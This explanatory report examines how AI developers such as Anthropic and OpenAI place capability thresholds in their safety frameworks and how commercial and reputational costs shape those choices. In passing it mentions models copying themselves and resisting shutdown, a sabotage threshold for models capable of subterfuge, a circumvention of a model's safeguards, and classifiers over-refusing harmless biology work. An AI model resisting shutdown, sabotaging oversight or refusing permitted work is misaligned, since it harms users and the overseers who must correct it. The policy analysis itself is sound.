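# Commercial and reputational incentives in where AI developers place capability thresholds

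## What a capability threshold is and who decides where it goes

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers obligations for its developer. Biological weapons are the usual example. Once a model can give someone with ordinary scientific training real help in making one, the developer must add safeguards, tighten its security, restrict the model's release or stop work on it. Companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which have names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework that September.

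An AI developer usually writes its own capability thresholds, whereas an aircraft maker does not write the airworthiness rules for its own planes. The developer also chooses the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, pays for whatever follows, and can later rewrite the document that sets the thresholds. The value of a published threshold depends a good deal on how much discretion those choices leave the developer.

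### Six steps, followed through one example

Frameworks use different terms but follow the same sequence. The company names a dangerous capability, defines a threshold for it, attaches obligations to the threshold, tests its models, decides whether each one has crossed the threshold, and from time to time revises the framework. Help with biological weapons is a good example to follow through the sequence because eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) cover it in some form.

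Developers choose which dangers their thresholds cover. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, while OpenAI tracks only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's older weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the corresponding thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) name only chemical and biological ones. There may be good reasons for narrowing the list, but a capability that a framework leaves out won't trigger any response under that framework, however strong it gets.

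Anthropic's lower biological threshold describes a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its equivalent threshold, High, as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Google DeepMind's version concerns uplift, which is the extra ability a model gives its user. It applies when uplift to people with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm at severe scale. None of the three includes a number, so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the help was "significant".

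The baseline a model is compared with matters as much as the adjective in the threshold's definition. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares with a world that has no generative AI. Under either baseline, a chatbot that a rival released last year does not count as something the novice already had. If a company measured against the tools available today, each new model would appear to add less, because rivals' releases would keep raising the baseline. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which can be read to mean that a model stays below the threshold whenever another tool offers the same help.

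Developers decide where to place a threshold separately from what crossing it obliges them to do, so the same threshold can carry heavy or light obligations. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model that reaches Critical, the next level up, needs safeguards while still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Anthropic's current policy lists its own plans for each threshold alongside recommendations for the whole industry. Its upper biological threshold describes a model that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. For this threshold, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to share policy recommendations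 with governments. It recommends that the industry protect against theft by well-resourced attackers, at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Developers use tests to turn a threshold's wording into measurements. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, checked how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark of laboratory biology. A company chooses these tests itself and decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 review of its first year. According to the review, some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or sampling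 several answers and keeping the best. One round had finished three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and its new policy lengthened the interval to six months. The missing techniques matter more than the delay because a badly prompted model scores lower and looks safer.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then make the final decision. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the same risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership approves or rejects.

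OpenAI's best-documented threshold decision concerns hacking. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra had crossed it. A model can cross the threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The published evidence included a perfect score on an exploit-writing benchmark, a complete attack on a hardened browser and another that took full control of a hardened operating system. Whether that amounts to "many" systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI's staff judged that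 Astra had crossed the threshold, which delayed its development and release. So discretion does not always favour the developer's commercial interests. Something similar seems to have happened with biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI had tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top biological threshold.

Last, the company can revise the document. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. It can be hard to tell what effect a revision has had, as the upper biological threshold shows. In version 2.2, from May 2025, the threshold described a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The present wording describes a well-funded team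 and a model that replaces a leading specialist. It covers smaller groups, which would make the threshold easier to cross, but it also requires the model to do more, which would make it harder to cross. Anthropic said it made its May 2026 revision to track the threat better. That may well be right, but outsiders have little to check it against.

The company that would have to meet the obligations makes the choice at each step. Without lying, it could avoid an expensive obligation by naming a narrower danger, defining the threshold with a stronger adjective, testing with less effort, or waiting for the next revision, and it could defend each choice on its own. Outside checks are limited. Anthropic requires an external review of its risk report when a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, or when the Long-Term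 Benefit Trust asks for one. A review the trust requests may stay private, and the reviewers have no veto in either case.

### The documents in force

These are the frameworks at five of the largest developers.

| Company | Framework | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, dated 15 April 2025; OpenAI announced changes in August 2026 |
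| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 |

The last three rows list the documents METR compared in December 2025. All three companies had said they would update their frameworks, so any of them may have a newer version by December 2026.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way as models reached levels that had been only hypothetical when most of the framework was written in 2023. OpenAI still applied the existing framework to GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September. A separate document from May, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains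 how OpenAI meets its legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

METR's comparison covers the five companies above plus Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven address the security of model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine specify when evaluations happen, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

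By METR's count, Amazon and xAI have thresholds but no conditions for halting development, and xAI and Magic have thresholds but no stated intention to test for full ability. A threshold is weak without that intention, because almost any model can score below it if the testing doesn't draw out the model's full ability. METR made its counts before Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, so the Anthropic entries describe an older document.

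### What governments require

Governments have begun to require or encourage frameworks of this kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the companies' earlier documents served as a foundation for the American and European rules below.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025.

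California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute sets no such thresholds itself, but a company that departs from its published framework may be breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. It again leaves each developer to work out what level of ability is dangerous.

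The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the most specific about thresholds. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The last requirement guarantees some headroom, meaning distance between a threshold and what current models can do, but sets no upper limit on it. A threshold just ahead of the model would meet the requirement, as would one many years ahead.

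### Too high, too low, or just hard to place

One of two opposing suspicions about company thresholds is that a developer sets them so high that no model it plans to sell will reach them, so the obligations never take effect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, expresses concern about thresholds, "especially for cyber". Astra reached that version's top cyber threshold sixteen months after OpenAI published it, so at least that threshold was not out of reach for long.

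The other suspicion is that a developer sets a threshold low, where crossing it requires only what the company already does, and then gets credit for being careful. Anthropic's lower biological threshold now commits it to "maintain or improve" protections it already runs. Those protections were expensive to build and still cost money to maintain, but a model that crosses the threshold today adds few new obligations.

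Both patterns could have an innocent explanation, which is that nobody knows how to place these lines well. Ideally, a line would be based on risk and sit at the level of ability where a model's expected added harm exceeds what society will tolerate, whatever the obligations cost the company. In its simplest form, the expected added harm per year is N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, where N is the number of groups that would attempt an attack in a year, p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success without and with the model, and H is the harm a successful attack does.

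Suppose ten groups try each year to build a weapon, a success kills a million people, and the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. The model then adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, or 1,000 if only one group tries. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A developer's tests provide evidence about the increase in the chance of success (p₁ − p₀), usually for only part of the work, and a company laboratory cannot measure the number of groups that try (N). How much expected harm to tolerate is a political question. Two honest teams could easily reach answers that differ by a factor of ten, and each could then look as if it had an ulterior motive.

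Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving". xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores, which outsiders can check more easily but which may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it added that such decisions needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the longer term, it proposes that third parties, probably under national regulation, determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

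## What crossing a threshold costs, and how that cost bears on the choice

When a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to pay for the safeguards that follow: computing power to run filters, people to maintain them and stronger security for the model's weights. These obligations sometimes delay release by months, and the developer may lose customers who run into the filters during ordinary work. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which has had such obligations since May 2025 and has written about them at length, so any estimate relies heavily on one company's experience.

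### Filters and refused requests

A common safeguard against misuse is the classifier, a small AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic, an early version added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. At those rates, a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would spend another $237 million and refuse about 3,800 more of every million harmless requests.

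The cost then fell quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor whose first check uses little computing, reads all traffic, and passes only about 5.5% of it to a second, more computationally demanding stage. For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic tested it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. The refusal rate was 0.05%, and the computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous system's, or roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. The imaginary company's bill would drop to about $10 million.

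Refusals rose again with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with classifiers deliberately tuned to catch some harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and passed the user to a weaker model. A session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

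In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and cut these interruptions by about 85%. It said the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content, so most of the gain seems to have come from drawing the boundary more accurately. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, a market it says it wants to serve.

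Much of the expense is staff time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had to build the classifiers into production systems, keep them cheap to run, answer customer complaints about false alarms, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that partners selling the models elsewhere ran the same classifiers. He is "pretty uncertain" whether this one goal deserved all the effort.

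Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is one founder's impression, not backed by a count of lost customers. But Anthropic evidently took such complaints seriously, since its September release, Fable 5.1, had roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session for some users.

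### Data, security and time

A separate safeguard cost Anthropic business in regulated industries. Some attacks are split into many small tasks across several accounts, and spotting them requires records of what users did. Anthropic therefore began storing data for 30 days with Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability. The next day, Microsoft was reported to be limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described banks, healthcare providers and law firms that could not adopt the models.

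Anthropic redesigned the system with more than 100 customers, so that the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and automated monitoring sends its warnings to the customer's staff. It charges nothing for this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that eligible customers will have no data retention until the new system is ready. For those customers, the company has temporarily given up the records it had introduced to catch the most sophisticated misuse. The safeguard cost Anthropic sales, which led the company to change it within three months.

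The cost of securing model weights is harder to estimate. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines RAND's five security levels. The first resists amateurs, the third resists organised criminals or dishonest insiders, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. RAND concluded that the fifth level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of a task force devoted to the fifth level estimated that most leading developers were finishing the second level and moving to the third, but stressed that none of them publishes this information.

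Researchers have since worked on specifying what the fifth level would take. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and in August RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for purpose-built facilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, calls for a national programme to reach that level. A single company can't reach it just by deciding to spend the money.

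Meeting even the lower levels takes resources from other work. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's push to meet its own security standard focused largely on a few measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that this drew effort away from duller improvements that would have protected the company against many more kinds of attack.

Crossing a threshold can also delay a release. Anthropic said that perfecting the biology classifiers before launch would have held Fable 5 back "by weeks or months". When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI had delayed after pausing some of its work, an investor quoted by Axios called the timing "quite a flex". Karnofsky expected far worse consequences from Anthropic's upper thresholds. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one would have forced the company to pause or slow down unilaterally,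 which he thought could be "extremely damaging". He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years except to pause development, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

The consequences of crossing a threshold range from an expense equal to about 1% of a company's computing bill to the loss of its competitive position. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had met its first serious set of obligations "at reasonable costs" but that the later ones might be impossible for one company to meet.

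### A developer that counts only its own gains and losses

A simple formula shows how such differences could affect where a company puts a threshold. Suppose that a developer ignores risk to the public and picks the line that maximises

V = B − qK

V is the threshold's value to the company over a year. B is the benefit of having the threshold, in reputation and in goodwill from regulators. The chance that one of the company's models crosses it during the year is q, and K is the cost of the obligations if that happens.

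Suppose also that the company can set one of three thresholds for the same danger, or none. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. A low threshold earns the most credit because it looks the most cautious, but the company will almost certainly cross it.

| Line | B | q | V if K = 10 | V if K = 45 | V if K = 100 | V if K = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 0.9 | 51 | 19.5 | −30 | −2,640 |
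| Middle | 40 | 0.4 | 36 | 22 | 0 | −1,160 |
| High | 20 | 0.01 | 19.9 | 19.6 | 19 | −10 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low line brings 20 more in benefit than the middle one, but the company's probability of crossing it is 0.5 higher, so the two are equally good when the cost K is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. Below that, the company prefers the low line. It prefers the middle line when K is between 40 and about 51 (20 ÷ 0.39), the high line from there to 2,000 (20 ÷ 0.01), and no line at all above 2,000.

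So a company with a single, unchanging motive would set low thresholds where the resulting obligations are cheap, high thresholds where they are expensive, and none for dangers whose obligations would ruin it. An observer might credit the company with caution for the low thresholds and accuse it of cynicism for the high ones, even though the same calculation produced both.

The high line is the company's best choice when crossing costs anywhere from about 51 to 2,000, because a company that expects never to cross a line barely cares what crossing would cost and can promise almost anything. The middle line is best only between 40 and 51. If its benefit were below about 37.5, it would never be best, and the company would go straight from the low line to the high one as the cost rose. Middle thresholds may be rare for this reason, though different invented figures would widen the range in which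 the middle line is best.

The result also depends on outsiders being able to tell a strict line from a lax one. If all three lines earned the same benefit, the high line would be the best choice at any cost above zero. The vague wording of real thresholds therefore matters commercially, because a reader who can't tell whether "significantly help" is stricter than "meaningful counterfactual assistance" can't reward the company that chose the stricter phrase.

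A developer can also keep the low line and cut its obligations. If K is 100, moving from the low line to the high one raises V from −30 to 19. Keeping the low line and cutting its obligations to 30 raises V to 33, which is better unless the company loses more than 14 in credit by doing so.

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it said that it could have defined its higher safeguards in ways that made compliance easy, but that doing so would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It instead separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Both approaches make crossing a threshold less burdensome, but Anthropic's lets outsiders see that the burden has been reduced and adjust the credit they give.

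Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that impossible targets don't make a company safer. In his view, staff respond best to goals that are ambitious and achievable, and a safety policy should get the most risk reduction it can "per unit of business pain". By his account, he and his colleagues originally derived the obligations from an abstract view of what would keep risk low, and he assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't manage. Cost seems to have entered later, once the company was close enough to the upper thresholds to see what they would require. He doesn't believe that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

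Hacking is a less clear case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy postponed defining a threshold for it and that version 3.0 dropped the category. A company avoiding ruinous obligations would do the same. Yet four months after version 3.0, Anthropic released Fable 5 with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, many of them against hacking, and so took on a large part of the burden without a threshold requiring it. Anthropic gave a more innocent explanation in version 2.2, that neither the right threshold nor the right safeguards were clear yet. Still, a company with no written threshold is freer to loosen its safeguards when customers complain, as Anthropic did in September.

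### A line that ignores the company's costs

A risk-based line sits where a model's expected added harm passes what society will tolerate. The earlier sum for that harm let the model change only an attack's chance of success, p. A model can also lead more groups to try, which raises N, or make each success more destructive, which raises H. A fuller version allows for all three:

added harm = (N₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × H₀)

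The subscript 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. Anterola and colleagues add up the differences over every type of attacker and multiply by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. They set the factor at 1 for public access through the company's own service and below 1 for access restricted to vetted users. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model.

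One proposal for common minimum thresholds across the industry estimates how far a company would have to restrict dangerous access to a model to keep the added harm from hacking within a tolerated level. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It sets the tolerated level at $1 billion in damage, a figure taken from California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to that much damage or to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On the proposal's central assumptions, a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stays under $1 billion only if the company cuts dangerous access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow. That implies public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

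These numbers are rough. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs for illustration, and they compare a yearly total with a legal figure for a single incident. Their conclusion about public release holds even at the bottom of the $100 billion to $1 trillion range, but the 1.5% rises and falls with the starting estimate. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

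This calculation leaves out the company's costs. Suppose that in the invented example, harm reaches the tolerated level exactly at the middle line. A company that maximises V chooses the low line if K is 30, which is stricter than the risk requires, and the high line if K is 100, which is too lax. If K is 45, it chooses the middle line, which is correct, but for reasons unrelated to safety. The risk-based line stays at the middle in all three cases. It would move if more people attempted attacks or if the company released the model more widely.

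However, the tolerated level of risk is a political choice, and people may reasonably accept more risk from a technology that benefits them more. Blocking biology questions delays medical research as well as Anthropic's sales. A government could consider the harm to research and ignore the harm to sales, but a company that makes the judgement itself bears the harm to sales directly and has an incentive to describe it as harm to research.

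### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the many people at AI companies who care about the risks. Karnofsky describes how they make a published goal effective. Once leadership has publicly declared a goal, anyone whose work endangers it runs into objections, and missing it leads to embarrassment and poor performance reviews. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its level of resistance to misuse without this pressure. In the formula, these internal consequences of missing a promise would be separate from the burden of the obligations. He adds that, as far as he could see, nobody sacrificed every other goal to the policy, and that he wouldn't have wanted them to.

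Liability is also missing. A company that had to compensate victims would count some of the public's losses as its own, and its preferred line would move closer to the risk-based one. How much closer depends on who pays and who benefits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses. The developer and the businesses can both spend money on making the system safer. Accidents hurt the businesses, which pay more for a safer system, so the developer earns something from safety even if no accident damages its own name. But the developer bargains over the fee and captures only part of the gain, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. In this analysis, legal minimum standards raise spending on safety, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the developer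 out of the market.

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable for accidents and gets a similar result. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice but not catastrophes, so it offers little direct evidence about biological weapons. The shortfall may well be larger there, since most victims of an attack would never have been customers and would have had no influence on the price.

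The largest omission is probably harm to the company itself. A disaster involving its model could destroy its reputation or lead the government to act against it, and a company with strict thresholds should be less exposed. The calculation can include this by subtracting another term, rL, where L is the loss and r is the chance of it in a year. If L is $1,000 million and r is 1% with the low line, 2% with the middle one and 5% with the high one or none (again, invented figures), the company keeps the low line until K reaches 60 rather than 40, and the middle line until about 128 rather than 51. Self-interest alone makes it noticeably more careful, though the high line is still the company's best choice over most of the range.

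Anthropic suffered a loss of this kind in June 2026, three days after it released Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 from all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

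The episode shows how quickly a government can take a product off the market, and a board that watched it would presumably put a higher value on L. But Fable 5 had the widest safety margin Anthropic had ever used, and the government acted anyway. If caution doesn't reliably reduce the chance of such a loss, a company has less incentive to be cautious.

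## Setting a threshold beyond the reach of coming models

A developer that wants more headroom can get it without setting an absurd threshold, by adding one demanding word to the definition. That word can put the threshold a model generation or two further away, and the company can usually give a respectable reason for choosing it. Revisions are a good place to look for this, because readers can compare the same company's two descriptions of the same danger.

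### Demanding words

Requiring a model to do a whole job without people can put a threshold beyond the reach of coming models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research at the ability to "fully automate" the job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), a model can reach the Critical biology threshold by carrying out the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat "without human intervention". If a model did 95% of a research team's work almost instantly and people did the other 5%, the team would finish in about a twentieth of the time, but the model would not have fully automated the work.

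There is a reasonable case for the word. Complete automation is easier to recognise than partial automation, and it marks the point at which the work no longer needs anyone who might refuse or notice a mistake. Both companies also included another way for a model to cross the threshold. OpenAI's biology threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, and Anthropic's upper research threshold concerned the speed of progress.

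Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" raises the threshold in another way, because a model crosses it only if nothing else could have done the same job. OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced its own criteria for which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. A harm also counts if AI makes it possible for new people, at a larger scale or for less money, so the criterion is easier to meet than it sounds.

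The comparison date can determine whether any model crosses the threshold. Suppose that 2% of novice groups could build a weapon with the tools of 2021, and that three companies then successively release models that raise the figure to 6%, 10% and 14%. If the threshold is a rise of ten percentage points, the third model crosses it when compared with the tools of 2021. If each developer instead compares its model with the best tool already on sale, each model adds only four points and none crosses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) avoids this for its upper biological threshold by suggesting the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Meta's word does not specify which baseline to use.

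Companies can also require the harm to be very large. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose this high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, the corresponding figures are 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's figures are at least 20 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for economic damage. A model that could help criminals do $20 billion of damage in one attack would be a concern under the Frontier Governance Framework but might fall outside the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's own thresholds.

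Anthropic has both raised and lowered the scale of harm its weapons thresholds require. In May 2025, its lower threshold covered help with making and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with no minimum scale. In February 2026 it added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so help with a chemical weapon that might kill a dozen people no longer clearly counts. For the upper threshold, the February wording required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Three months later Anthropic reduced this to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

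The simplest way to create headroom is to have no threshold. Anthropic set none for persuasion in 2025 because it was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological weapons as a "Research Category", without levels, because it says the essential knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get. It also puts models' ability to copy themselves and resist shutdown in this category. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for that ability, but in October 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that models at the original threshold would not need stronger safeguards.

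Anthropic once limited this freedom by promising to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, which would have kept at least one defined threshold ahead of its models. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

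### Two research thresholds become one

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. It introduced a single threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) merged the two in February 2026.

| Version | What a model, or AI progress, must do | What Anthropic must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|
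| 2.2, lower line | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher | Secure the weights against non-state thieves, and make a written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| 2.2, upper line | Cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least secure the weights against state-level thieves, and probably make the written case |
| 3.0, only line | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better jailbreak testing, reports with outside review |
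| 3.4, only line | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of progress | As in 3.0 |

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. According to GovAI, the threshold Anthropic kept in February uses its existing definition of the upper threshold. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, along with its promise of a written case about models that pursue unintended goals. The security part of the old obligation was already in place.

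Anthropic did add a related threshold for sabotage, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A model might well reach this level before it could replace a junior researcher. However, the new threshold comes with a lighter duty. Under the old threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels. For sabotage, it plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its regular Risk Reports. It says it expects to meet a stricter standard but can't guarantee this.

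Anthropic gave no separate reason for the merger in the policy. Its general argument for the rewrite was that no single company can keep the industry's risk low and that detailed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. It also conceded that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter obligations, which would closely resemble those it had just removed.

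In the same month, Anthropic had called its decision that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold more subjective than it would like. A company that deletes a threshold just as its models approach it looks as if it is avoiding the obligation. But a threshold nobody can judge is a poor one, and a conscientious team might have deleted it for that reason. If Anthropic wanted a threshold that was easier to judge, it didn't get one. By July it was writing that the new threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

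The present wording is more demanding than it looks. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI tools raised the yearly gain from ninefold to 27-fold, progress would be only one and a half times as fast, since 27 is 9 to the power 1.5, and Anthropic would still be below the threshold.

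In July, Anthropic also ruled out a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and also twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without much help from AI. Suppose that fastest pace is 1 and a chip shortage would have cut it to 0.5. AI tools that bring the pace back up to 1 have doubled it, but they would have to quadruple it, to 2, to meet the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and it doesn't count a steady overall pace as runaway.

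The baseline for that comparison can also rise over time. The February version used progress from 2018 to 2024. The July version uses the fastest extended progress without significant AI contributions, measured over at least three model generations. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up of 2025 came from causes other than AI. If that faster period now counts as the baseline, and if it was, say, one and a half times as fast as the earlier average, then progress has to reach three times the old average, rather than twice, to cross the threshold. The change may be correct as measurement, but it still means that Anthropic's judgement about what caused one year's progress helps to set its own threshold.

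Another part of the July wording makes the threshold easier to meet by letting Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic used this provision within four months. According to Zinner, it said in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Anthropic therefore reached the threshold that survived the merger less than nine months after the merger, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it kept only the upper threshold so that it would never cross it.

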